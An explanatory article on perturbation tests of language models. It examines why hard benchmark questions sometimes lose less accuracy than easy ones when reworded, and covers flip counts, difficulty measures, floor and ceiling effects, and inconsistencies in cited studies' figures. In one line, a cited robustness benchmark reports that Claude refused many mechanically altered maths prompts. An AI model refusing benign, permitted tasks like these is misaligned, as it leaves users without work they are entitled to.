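# Why hard questions sometimes lose less accuracy than easy ones when they are altered

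## What a perturbation test measures and what makes a question hard

A perturbation test checks whether a language model still answers questions correctly after their wording, names, numbers or format are changed. Researchers take questions from a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions with known answers) and run the model on both the original and altered versions. A model that can really solve an arithmetic problem about apples should also solve it when the apples are changed to pears, but accuracy often falls. Some studies report that hard questions lose less accuracy than easy ones, or even gain accuracy, although one might expect the hardest questions to lose the most.

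In *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 100 programming exercises before and after another model retold each one as a story, keeping its examples and constraints. Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy fell from 100% to 93.9% on the easy exercises and from 98% to 96% on the medium ones, but rose from 76.5% to 88.2% on the hard ones. Roh and colleagues suggest that friendlier wording "may facilitate deeper reasoning under challenge".

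The percentages fit difficulty tiers of 33, 50 and 17 exercises, which means that the easy tier lost two exercises and the hard tier gained two. The paper also reports an overall score of 97.4% for this test, which is hard to reconcile with tiers that add up to 94 correct answers out of 100. These few exercises may show that the model reasons more when the question is hard, or the result may have a more mundane explanation.

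### The paired test

In a perturbation test, a model answers a question, and a scorer compares its answer with the correct one. The experimenter then alters the question, works out the correct answer to the altered version, and tests the same model on it with the same settings and scoring rule. Because every altered question has its own original, a difference in accuracy cannot come from one set covering harder topics.

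An invented example is the question "A baker fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. How many rolls are left?" The options are (A) 13, (B) 15, (C) 19 and (D) 24, and B is correct.

| Change | What the model now reads | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "A baker makes 4 trays of 6 rolls, then sells 9. How many rolls remain?" | 15, still option B |
| Number change | 5 trays, 7 rolls on each, 8 rolls sold, with new options | 27 |
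| Irrelevant sentence | The original plus "The bakery opened 12 years ago." | 15, still option B |
| Reordering of options | (A) 24, (B) 19, (C) 13, (D) 15 | 15, now option D |

The last column matters, as a separate experiment by Roh and colleagues shows. They reversed the goal of each exercise, for example from maximising a quantity to minimising it, but many of the automatic checks still expected the old answer, so models failed them by following the new instruction and passed by ignoring it. As a result, neither high nor low scores were good evidence of how robust a model was.

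Real tests use many more alterations than these four. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) lists 68 in 11 families, from doubled spaces to round-trip translation. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a contest about telling robust answers from fragile ones, includes renaming variables and moving the same mathematics into a different subject area.

Different alterations of the same question can also affect a model's answer differently. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a multiple-choice problem about a complex number that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered correctly. Given seven altered versions, including a reordering, a dialogue and a Chinese translation, the model kept the right answer in two, chose the same wrong option in three, and produced no readable answer in the other two. A test that used only one of these versions could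 have found the model's answer either stable or unstable.

### Keeping the difficulty and raising it

An accuracy drop measures robustness only if the altered question is about as hard as the original. Most studies check a slightly different condition. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts an alteration as meaning-preserving if it keeps the correct answer and all the information the solver needs. A language model judged samples of every alteration, and human experts labelled samples of the riskiest ones. Of the judged cases, 99.8% kept all the crucial information.

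These checks are good evidence that the answer is unchanged but weaker evidence that the difficulty is, since a question full of typing errors keeps its answer but takes more work to read. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses comparable checks while deliberately making the alterations stronger at each level, with heavier paraphrasing or more padding. *LPDS* (2026) shows that versions of a maths question with identical logic can differ in difficulty for models.

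Other alterations raise the difficulty on purpose:

- *MATH-Perturb* (2025) separates simple perturbations, after which the original method of solution still works, from hard perturbations, in which an equally small edit makes that method useless.
- *LANTERN* (2026) replaces the correct option with "None of These", so the model has to reject every other option instead of recognising the right one.
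- Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, analyse contest problems with an added premise that contradicts the rest of the problem. The correct response is then that no solution exists.

A model that fails these has failed a harder task, which is useful to know but differs from failing a reworded version of a task it could do. Averaging the results over both kinds of change hides which kind lowered a tier's accuracy.

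### What the accuracy drop counts

Every question in a paired test lands in one of four cells, depending on whether the model was right before the change and whether it was right after. Here is an invented result for 100 questions:

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| **Original wrong** | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| **Total** | 73 | 27 | 100 |

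Accuracy goes from 80% to 73%, so the accuracy drop is 7 percentage points. The 68 questions that the model got right both times count towards both accuracies and cancel out. What remains is the 12 right-to-wrong flips minus the 5 wrong-to-right flips, which is again 7. In general, with *b* right-to-wrong flips and *c* wrong-to-right flips among *n* questions:

accuracy drop = 100 × (*b* − *c*) / *n*

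Seventeen answers flipped in this example, but the drop in accuracy equals only the losses minus the repairs. Seven losses and no repairs would give the same drop, and so would 27 losses and 20 repairs. In practice, when Tran swapped in easily confused words, average accuracy hardly changed on any model, yet around fifty answers changed on each. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports the flips in each direction separately for this reason.

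Some flips come from chance rather than the alteration, because many models pick their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently on a second run. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so they treat the variation they saw across versions of a question as an upper limit on what the alterations caused.

This makes the Gemini result look less definite. The model had solved all 33 easy exercises, so none could flip from wrong to right, and exactly two must have flipped from right to wrong. In the hard tier, it began with 13 right and 4 wrong and had a net gain of two. The published percentages fit two wrong-to-right flips and none the other way, three and one, or four and two. In the last case, more than a third of the hard tier would have flipped, which few people would call robust.

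The easy tier also shows a ceiling effect, a distortion that arises because accuracy is near 100% and can hardly rise. A floor effect is a small measured loss that arises because accuracy is already near the lowest possible value. Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct solved one of the 17 hard exercises in their original form, so it could lose at most that one when they were altered. The floor depends on the chance level, the accuracy that random guessing would give, which is 25% for a question with four options and practically zero for a program that has to pass a set of checks.

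Stable accuracy and rising accuracy are therefore different findings. Accuracy on a hard tier can look stable because few answers flipped, because losses and repairs cancelled out, or because the model had few right answers to lose. A rise requires more repairs than losses, and the new right answers could come from clearer wording, an altered version that happens to be easier, lucky guessing or better reasoning. A floor on accuracy limits losses but does not turn wrong answers into right ones, so an explanation for stability may not explain a gain.

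### Six ways to call a question hard

The explanation also depends on what "hard" means. Three of the common measures of difficulty are based on people or on the question itself. Human labels record the judgement of a teacher, an expert or a contest organiser. Solver ratings use people's results, such as the share of students who failed the question in a trial. Step counts give the number of steps in a worked solution.

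The remaining measures are based on models. Researchers can count how many other models fail a question, or how often the tested model itself fails it (model-relative difficulty). Model-relative difficulty is closest to what robustness researchers want, but using the same answers to sort the questions and to measure the loss can bias the results. Researchers can also measure the length of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes before its answer.

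Failure counts often go through item response theory, a method from educational testing. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each solver an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, and sets the probability of a right answer at

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A solver whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Fitting the formula to a large table of right and wrong answers gives a difficulty for each question.

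Several groups have checked whether these measures pick out the same questions, mostly with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put questions in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared results from real students with the answers of 21 models. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) fitted difficulties to the answers of thousands of models from a public leaderboard, and *RIDE* (2025) did the same with 35 models on competition mathematics. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared the length of models' reasoning with the time people took. Bao and colleagues used eight models on two sets of competition problems, HARP and AMC.

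| Measures compared | Questions | Rank correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student results and model failures | US medical licensing exam | 0.13 | Li and colleagues |
| Student results and model failures | SAT mathematics | 0.39 | Li and colleagues |
| Human ratings and model failures | Competition mathematics | 0.34 | *RIDE* |
| Human labels and model failures | HARP; AMC | 0.35; 0.54 | Bao and colleagues |
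| Number of steps and model failures | GSM8K (school word problems); MATH (competition problems) | 0.49; −0.08 | Kordi and colleagues |
| Failures of two separate groups of four models | HARP; AMC | 0.52; 0.85 | Bao and colleagues |
| Solution length and failures of other models | HARP; AMC | 0.57; 0.49 | Bao and colleagues |
| Reasoning length and human solving time | Visual puzzles | 0.16 to 0.30 | Wang |

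People and models agree only weakly to moderately on what is hard, partly because models score near the ceiling on many questions. Li and colleagues found that over 90% of the models could solve 70.4% of the medical questions that students found hardest (the top third by difficulty). A "hard" tier built from student results would consist mostly of questions that are easy for models, so it would be unsurprising if their accuracy changed little when the questions were reworded.

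Expert labels have a similar weakness. *How Hard is Math?* (Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman, 2026) examined 360 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The experts' difficulty levels tracked human contestants' scores closely, with a correlation of 0.80, but the accuracy of six language models stayed roughly flat across the levels. None of the six was a dedicated reasoning model, so newer systems might behave differently.

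Other models' failure rates depend on which models are used, although they seem like the better measure of difficulty. On HARP, the difficulty rankings from two groups of four models had a correlation of only 0.52.

Reasoning length is easy to collect but hard to interpret as a measure of difficulty. In Wang's visual puzzles, models' reasoning was typically about twice as long when the answer was wrong as when it was right, so sorting questions by length partly sorts them by whether the model failed. The relationship between length and difficulty also varies between models. *m2sv* (2026), a test of matching maps to street photographs, found that Gemini 3 Pro wrote more on items that people found harder, while small Qwen models trained further for the task wrote almost the same amount on every item. According to *Performative Thinking?* (2025), reasoning length increases with difficulty on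 problems that resemble the training data, but not on problems with a different structure.

Even under a single measure of difficulty, the relation between difficulty and robustness can differ between datasets. Ishraq and colleagues defined difficulty as the length of one model's reasoning, estimated it from the internal states of the tested models, and asked whether easier problems were more robust. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen robust problem ranks as easier than a randomly chosen fragile one, with 0.5 meaning no relation. The score was 0.88 on olympiad-style problems, although from just 34 labelled cases. It was 0.35 on the MATH set, where harder problems tended to be more robust.

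## What studies find when they split results by difficulty

Few studies report accuracy losses separately for easy and hard questions, and those that do disagree. In some, hard questions lose less accuracy than easy ones or even gain some. In others, they lose about as much or more. The results differ partly because the studies define "hard" differently, and partly because some difficulty tiers contain few questions and some of the scoring is questionable.

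### Where hard questions lose less or gain

Roh and colleagues published 45 results for hard programming exercises, including the rise in Gemini-2.5-Flash's score. They took 100 exercises from LeetCode, a website for practising programming, and had LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite them in five ways: turning them into stories, turning them into games, moving them into another field (a list of numbers became "daily revenue"), changing their examples, and adding constraints that were meant to be irrelevant. Nine models from 2023 to early 2025 then wrote one program for each version, and each program had to pass a set of automatic checks.

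On stories, Gemini solved two more hard exercises (a gain of 11.7 points) and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct solved four more (23.5 points). The suggestion that friendlier wording may help models reason more deeply is based on these two gains.

An exact paired test shows how little that proves. If the stories made no real difference, a flip would be as likely to go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, like a coin toss. The test works out how often coin tosses alone would give a result at least as one-sided as the observed one. The case most favourable to the stories is that they repaired some answers and broke none:

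- Gemini-2.5-Flash, two repairs: p = 2 × (1/2)² = 0.5
- LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, four repairs: p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

The factor of 2 is there because two or four losses would have been just as one-sided as two or four gains. Researchers usually ask for a p-value below 0.05, which takes at least six flips, all in the same direction. No hard-tier gain is larger than four exercises, so none could meet that standard on its own.

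The two gains are also a selection. Each tier has 45 results, one for every combination of nine models and five rewrites:

| Tier | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (33 exercises) | 6 | 35 | 4 |
| Medium (50) | 7 | 36 | 2 |
| Hard (17) | 20 | 23 | 2 |

Accuracy on the hard exercises fell slightly more often than it rose, so these results don't show hard questions reliably gaining. But the hard tier held up better than the other two. In 37 of the 45 combinations it lost fewer points than the easy tier or gained more, although in four of these the difference was less than one point. The 45 combinations are weaker evidence than 45 separate experiments would be, because they reuse the same 17 hard exercises and nine models.

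Whether accuracy rose or fell depended mostly on the model. Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.0-Flash, DeepSeek-Coder-33B and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct account for 19 of the 20 rises, while both Claude models and DeepSeek-14B lost accuracy under every rewrite. DeepSeek-Coder-33B solved only two hard exercises before the rewrites, so it, like LLaMA, had little accuracy to lose.

These results don't fit the reasoning explanation well. Accuracy rose under all five rewrites for DeepSeek-Coder-33B and LLaMA, which had no special training in reasoning. It never rose for DeepSeek-14B and DeepSeek-7B, which had such training. The pattern isn't consistent, though, because Roh and colleagues also class the two Gemini models as reasoning models.

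Adding up the exercises solved by all nine models gives a steadier picture of what the stories did:

| Tier | All nine models, original → story | Without Claude-3.7-Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 244 → 225 of 297 | 211 → 209 of 264 |
| Medium | 291 → 237 of 450 | 245 → 220 of 400 |
| Hard | 64 → 66 of 153 | 53 → 58 of 136 |

Together, the nine models solved two more hard exercises as stories than in their original form. Nearly all of the loss on easy exercises came from Claude-3.7-Sonnet, which solved all 33 in their original form but only 16 as stories. Without that model, accuracy on easy exercises hardly changes and accuracy on medium ones falls the most, so the loss doesn't shrink steadily as difficulty rises.

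Roh and colleagues noticed that Claude's programs became simpler and lost their explanatory comments after the exercises were rewritten. In one example, the new program read a passenger's age from the wrong characters in a text string. Claude's accuracy collapsed on exercises that much weaker models still solved, so the drop might also have a technical cause, such as how the test collected Claude's programs.

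Roh and colleagues mainly conclude that models stay accurate on easy exercises and "break under Hard tasks". This describes how low the hard-tier scores are after rewriting. Most of those scores were already low before it, and accuracy fell less on hard exercises than on easy ones.

### Figures that do not fit together

The study's overall score for LLaMA on the stories doesn't match its tier results, which is another reason for caution. The overall score is 44.68%, a gain of 25.7 points, but the tier percentages amount to 15 easy, 2 medium and 5 hard exercises. That is 22 out of 100, a gain of only 3 points.

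The paper's best-known numbers have the same problem. The abstract reports accuracy changes ranging from a loss of 42.1% to a gain of 35.3%. The gain comes from LLaMA on exercises with changed examples, but the results by tier imply an accuracy of 31% rather than the reported 54.3%, which would make the gain 12 points. The loss comes from Claude-3.7-Sonnet on exercises with added constraints, where the results by tier imply a loss of 64 points.

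Other details cannot be correct as they stand. Roh and colleagues describe 11 exercises that Gemini-2.5-Flash solved only after the rewriter had added constraints, but the model had failed only five of the 100 originals. Qwen2.5-Coder's scores after the exercises were moved to another field (64.3%, 41.2% and 20.0%) don't correspond to whole numbers of exercises in the three tiers. Some exercises may have dropped out of the test, in which case the original and altered scores would cover different sets of exercises.

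Even so, *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) cites both ends of the headline range as evidence that small changes in phrasing can greatly change accuracy.

### A smaller loss on harder science questions

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) has larger difficulty tiers and simpler figures. It uses multiple-choice questions from ARC, a collection of school science questions in two parts. The harder part, ARC-Challenge, contains questions that two simple programs both got wrong, one based on searching text and the other on which words occur together. The rest form ARC-Easy.

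Two small models from 2024 each took the test with questions paraphrased by the other. The answer options stayed the same, and the models had to answer without a chain of thought.

| Model | Question set | Original accuracy | Paraphrased accuracy | Reported drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | ARC-Easy | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Mistral 7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Easy | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
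| Qwen2.5 7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.07 |

Mistral lost 4 points more on the easy questions than on the hard ones. With 300 easy and 299 hard questions, a difference of that size could still come from chance. The uncertainty depends on the number of flips. For *b* losses and *c* repairs among *n* questions, the standard error of the accuracy drop, in percentage points, is

100 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

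The uncertainty is smallest if paraphrasing turned no wrong answers into right ones. Mistral would then have 30 right answers turned wrong on ARC-Easy and 18 on ARC-Challenge, with standard errors of 1.7 and 1.4 points for the two drops. The difference between the drops would have a standard error of 2.2 points. If the rounded accuracies are exact, the 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.3 to 8.3 points, which just includes zero.

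Navarro Carranza found some repaired answers, so the true interval is wider. If each set had ten repairs, it would run from about −2 to 10 points. The result suggests a smaller loss on hard questions but doesn't establish one.

The two sets were almost equally difficult for Qwen, at 90% and 89% accuracy, so its nearly equal losses are weak evidence about the effect of difficulty. The paraphrases also add some doubt. The automatic checks required a new question to differ from the original and to be long enough, but did not test whether it meant the same thing. When paraphrases of a question kept failing the checks, the test reused the original, which could not show any loss.

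### Where the loss stays about the same

In some studies, the loss seems to have little to do with difficulty. In *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025) asked models whether two programs would always produce the same output. They then edited the programs, for example by renaming variables or swapping the two branches of a condition, and asked again. About half of the edits kept the programs' behaviour the same, and the rest deliberately changed it.

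Oza and colleagues took the programs in their benchmark, CETBench, from Codeforces, a programming contest site that rates each problem's difficulty. They tested five ratings, from 900 (beginner) to 2200 (advanced), and concluded that the drop is about constant across them. For three of the four models, the plain accuracy drop does change little, staying between 10 and 14 points for Qwen2.5-Coder, between 18 and 21 for Mistral, and at about 24 for DeepSeek-Coder.

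The drop in accuracy is similar across difficulty ratings partly because of the scoring. Before the edits, half of the pairs were equivalent, so "yes" was the right answer for half of them. After the edits, it was right for only a quarter. DeepSeek-Coder answered "yes" to almost everything, so at every rating it was right about half of the time before the edits and a quarter of the time afterwards. Its steady 24-point drop therefore doesn't measure how it handles difficult programs.

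Oza and colleagues also calculated a balanced accuracy, which gives the "yes" pairs and the "no" pairs equal weight. It changes the picture considerably:

| Model | Plain drop at 900 | Plain drop at 2200 | Balanced drop at 900 | Balanced drop at 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 11.4 | 14.0 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7 | 17.8 | 8.0 | −1.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 24.3 | 24.0 | 0.0 | −0.6 |
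| GPT-4o | −1.5 | −6.9 | −0.8 | 4.2 |

(Qwen's balanced drop at 900 follows from its scores on the separate kinds of pair, because the published balanced score merely repeats the plain one.)

GPT-4o's plain accuracy rose after the edits, and it rose most on the hardest programs. Its balanced accuracy fell 4.2 points on the hardest programs and rose slightly on the beginner programs. The two measures differ because GPT-4o answered "no" more often as the programs became more advanced. Before any edits, it recognised about 73% of the equivalent but differently written pairs at rating 900, and only about 10% at 2200. A model that usually answers "no" gets a higher plain score when more of the right answers are "no", so someone who saw only the plain scores could wrongly conclude that GPT-4o does better when the task gets harder.

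Mistral changes in the opposite direction. Its balanced drop of 8 points becomes a small gain, but its original accuracy also falls from 76.3% to 58.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The ratings are also a doubtful measure of difficulty. They describe how hard it is to solve the contest problem, but the models only had to compare two finished programs. Qwen scored 80.6% on the original pairs at both 900 and 2200. The test at rating 900 draws its thousands of pairs from eight contest problems, so it covers much less variety than you would expect from its size. Oza and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.1, at rating 900. GPT-5.1 gained 4.8 points on plain accuracy and lost 0.8 on balanced accuracy.

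School mathematics gives another flat result. Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025), in *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, expected problems with more reasoning steps to suffer more from distractions, since a longer solution has more places to go wrong. They counted the sentences in each GSM8K problem's standard solution as its steps, and tested 13 models, mostly from 2024, with four kinds of addition:

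| Addition to the problem | Average loss, in points |
|---|---|
| Unrelated documents filling up to 90% of the model's input limit | 55.9 |
| An odd instruction, such as naming a colour before every adjective | 8.5 |
| Related but unnecessary details | 7.0 |
| The odd instruction and the unnecessary details together | 12.9 |

The accuracy lost from each addition varied by only five to ten points between short and long problems. Chatziveroglou and colleagues take this as a sign that models' resilience depends little on the length of the reasoning.

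The test was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Each experiment used only 56 problems to cover every number of steps, and GSM8K's test set contains just one problem with 11 steps, so there were few of the longest problems. Averaging over 13 models does not make up for this, because they all answered the same problems. The models also ran only once on most prompts, which adds random variation to the results.

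The largest loss also has little to do with arithmetic. When unrelated documents filled the input, models failed to give any answer about 30% of the time, and many repeated themselves endlessly. A model that never reaches the problem will fail whether the solution takes two steps or eight. The smaller additions test the original idea better, but a difference of one problem per model there changes overall accuracy by 1.8 points.

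### Where hard questions lose more

Other studies find that hard questions lose more accuracy than easy ones, as most people would expect. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested six models from spring 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 50 LeetCode exercises. They altered each exercise in up to ten steps. One series of edits deleted more and more of the text, another replaced ordinary words with obscure technical terms, and a third changed key words to their opposites, such as "max" to "min".

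Pass rates on the easy and medium exercises stayed high under all three alterations. On the hard exercises, they fell sharply when words were removed and fell most when technical terms replaced ordinary ones. Only some of the 50 exercises are hard, although each exercise appears in many versions.

These pass rates differ from ordinary measures of robustness because Ismailov and Asanova ran every program against the checks for the original exercise, even when the edit had changed the task. In one exercise about counting the segments of a text, the edit replaced "characters" with "phonemes" (units of speech sound), but the models still wrote the usual program and passed. The rewriting model was instructed to make a change that would cause the old solution to fail. A fall in the pass rate on hard exercises could therefore mean that models accounted for the change more often.

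When 90% of the text was deleted but the descriptive function name was kept, models still passed about 85% of the time. They could hardly have worked out the task from what remained, so they probably recognised a familiar exercise. Accuracy fell more on the hard tier, perhaps because hard exercises are less familiar or harder to guess from fragments. That would not mean that models are more sensitive to rewording on hard exercises.

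The comparison is more direct in mathematics. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) added distracting sentences to problems and found that some models lost 3% to 4% on the easier GSM8K but 5% to 10% on AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest for strong school students. These models clearly lost more on the harder problems, but the contest has only 30 of them, so a loss of 5% to 10% is about two or three problems in a single run.

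There is similar evidence from programming. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) looked for the smallest change to a task description that would make a model write a wrong program. Smaller changes were enough for tasks with more complex solutions, and for advanced topics such as running several processes at once. The method measures how far a model is from failing instead of counting failures after one fixed change. However, the four models tested (Gemini-pro, Codex, Llama 2 and Falcon 7B) all date from 2023 or earlier.

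### Evidence from newer models

Among studies that compare difficulties, Ishraq and colleagues tested the most recent models, including Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from 2026. Their two problem sets gave opposite results.

The labelling method counts a problem only if the model always solved the original, so hard problems that the model could not solve even before the rewrite cannot make its losses look small, as they can in tier averages. A problem is robust if accuracy falls by no more than 10 points under the most damaging rewrite, and fragile if it falls by at least 25. The result in favour of harder problems comes from 137 problems and a single model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. It also uses labels made under an older rule, which are not strictly comparable with labels made under this one.

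Other work from 2026 often tests only one level of difficulty. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 mechanical text changes to AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Leading models mostly kept their accuracy, except for Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* used easier problems, the 100 grade-school problems behind GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates variants of word problems. Its stronger models also handled changes to wording and format well, but all four models failed when added instructions conflicted with the task. Comparing these two studies cannot show whether accuracy falls more on hard or easy problems, because they use different changes and different models.

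The table below compares the studies that tested questions of different difficulty and have tiers or labelled sets of known approximate size.

| Study | Task | Models | What "hard" means | Size of the hard tier | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roh and colleagues | Writing programs | Nine, 2023 to early 2025 | LeetCode label | 17 exercises | Usually a smaller loss than on easy exercises; 20 rises and 23 falls |
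| Navarro Carranza | Science questions with options | Two, 2024 | Two simple programs failed the question | 299 questions | Smaller loss for Mistral, about equal for Qwen |
| Oza and colleagues | Judging whether programs are equivalent | Four, 2023 to 2024 | Codeforces rating of the underlying problem | Several thousand program pairs | About equal for three models on plain accuracy; mixed on balanced accuracy |
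| Chatziveroglou and colleagues | School word problems | Thirteen, mostly 2024 | More sentences in the solution | A few of the 56 problems | About equal |
| Ismailov and Asanova | Writing programs | Six, 2025 | LeetCode label | Part of 50 exercises | Larger loss under deletion and jargon |
| *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* | Mathematics | Up to 2025 | Contest problems instead of school problems | 30 problems | Larger loss |
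| Ishraq and colleagues | Mathematics | Small open models and gpt-oss-120b, 2025 to 2026 | Longer reasoning by one model | 34 and 137 labelled cases of all difficulties | Harder problems less robust in one set, more robust in the other |

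## How floors, ceilings and chance level shape the loss at each difficulty

Because of floor and ceiling effects, the same alteration can lower a model's accuracy by many points at one difficulty level and by few at another. A floor effect is a common explanation for why hard questions lose little accuracy, and it fits some published results. It doesn't fit others, because a ceiling effect also limits the loss on easy questions.

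### A constant increase in difficulty

The Rasch model makes it possible to calculate how much protection each tier gets. Its formula is simplest in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a right answer divided by that of a wrong one. For a model of ability θ and a question of difficulty β,

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ − β

An accuracy of 10% corresponds to log-odds of −2.2, 50% to 0, 75% to 1.1 and 95% to 2.9. Log-odds have no floor or ceiling.

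Now suppose that an alteration makes every question harder by the same amount, *d*. The log-odds then fall by *d* on every question. Accuracy doesn't fall equally, because the curve that turns log-odds into accuracy is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. If *x* stands for the log-odds, the slope of the curve is

e^(−x) / (1 + e^(−x))² = p(1 − p)

so for a small shift

accuracy drop ≈ 100 × *d* × p(1 − p)

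The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5. For *d* = 0.5, the losses in percentage points are:

| Original accuracy | Approximate drop | Exact drop |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 75% | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 12.2 |
| 25% | 9.4 | 8.2 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 3.7 |

Floor and ceiling effects reduce the accuracy lost on hard and easy questions, respectively. Under a constant shift, hard questions lose less than easy ones only if their original accuracy is further from 50%. For example, if a model gets 90% of the easy questions right, hard questions lose less only if it gets fewer than about 10% of them right.

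For large shifts, the point of greatest loss moves above 50%, but an exact version of the check works for shifts of any size. A constant shift makes the hard tier lose less only if accuracy on the original hard questions plus accuracy on the altered easy questions is below 100%.

### Checking the condition against published results

The programming study by Roh and colleagues includes models with very different starting accuracies. Here is what a constant shift of 0.5 would do to each of them:

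| Model | Easy, original | Hard, original | Predicted drop, easy | Predicted drop, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 100% | 76.5% | 0 | 10.1 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 100% | 64.7% | 0 | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek-14B | 97.0% | 58.8% | 1.9 | 12.4 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 97.0% | 47.1% | 1.9 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 90.9% | 35.3% | 5.1 | 10.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 81.8% | 35.3% | 8.6 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 84.8% | 11.8% | 7.6 | 4.3 |
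| Claude-3-Haiku | 51.5% | 41.2% | 12.3 | 11.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.4% | 5.9% | 10.6 | 2.2 |

For six of the nine models, the hard exercises should lose more. This prediction is firmest for the first four, whose sums stay above 100% under all five rewrites, so it holds for a shift of any size. Yet in 19 of the 20 overlapping combinations of these four models and five rewrites, the hard exercises lost less than the easy ones or gained more, although the difference was under one point in two of them. A floor cannot explain why Gemini-2.5-Flash did better on hard exercises than on easy ones, because the ceiling should have protected its easy exercises.

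LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct is a better candidate for a floor effect. A shift that lowered its accuracy by 11 points on easy exercises would lower it by only 2 points on hard ones, which is less than one exercise is worth. But its accuracy on hard exercises rose under every rewrite. An alteration that makes every question harder lowers the expected accuracy of every tier, however close that tier is to the floor.

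Low accuracy also doesn't prove that a floor caused the stability. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one word, ranging from polite to obscene, to the end of each of 900 questions with short open answers. Strongly obscene words lowered Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 24.4% to 15.6%, while LLaMA-3.2-1B's went from 11.1% to 11.8%, a change well within chance. The weaker model had less accuracy to lose, which could explain why it stayed stable.

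Gemma's loss equals a shift of 0.56 in log-odds. The same shift would have lowered LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy by 4.4 points, so the floor accounts for only about half of the difference between the two models. Any other difference between them could explain the rest. When Shimgekar and colleagues let the models write freely instead of answering with a single token (a word or piece of a word), the effects were smaller and mostly not significant.

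### When a tier mixes very different questions

The calculations above treat every question in a tier as equally hard, which can be badly wrong. Suppose a model solves half of a tier's questions 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A shift of 0.5 lowers accuracy by 3.0 points on the first half and 1.9 on the second, an average of 2.4, whereas a calculation from the tier's overall accuracy of 50% predicts a loss of about 12 points. The calculation should instead use the average of p(1 − p) over the questions, which is always smaller than the figure from the tier's overall accuracy unless all questions are equally hard.

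Real benchmarks are mixed in this way. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 school word problems into templates in 15 languages and generated 20 versions of each with new names and numbers. Lasting differences between the templates accounted for 93% of the variation in accuracy from one template to another, and variation among the versions accounted for the rest.

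*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a statistical critique of GSM-Symbolic in ICLR Blogposts, also suggests that a model's chance of success differs from problem to problem. If the model had the same chance p of solving every problem, the number it solved out of 100 would have a variance of 100 × p(1 − p) across sets. Scores across 50 sets of variants generally varied less than that, as expected when the chances differ.

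The 50% condition is therefore a first check. To apply it properly, researchers need the model's success rate on each question, which means running each question several times or generating several versions of it. If a hard tier has 40% accuracy because the model answers each question correctly about 40% of the time, altering the questions could lower that accuracy a lot. If the model instead almost always gets some questions right and the rest wrong, the tier's accuracy may hardly change.

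### Random answers

Some alterations may disrupt an answer without making the question harder in the Rasch sense. The model might lose track of the format, for example, and choose an option at random. Suppose this happens to a share *f* of the answers, regardless of whether they would have been right, and that there are *k* options. The new accuracy is (1 − *f*)p + *f*/*k*, so

accuracy drop = *f* × (p − 1/*k*)

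With open answers, 1/*k* is practically zero. If a fifth of the answers become random, the drops in percentage points are:

| Original accuracy | Four options | Open answer |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 19 |
| 75% | 10 | 15 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 |
| 25% | 0 | 5 |
| 10% | −3 | 2 |

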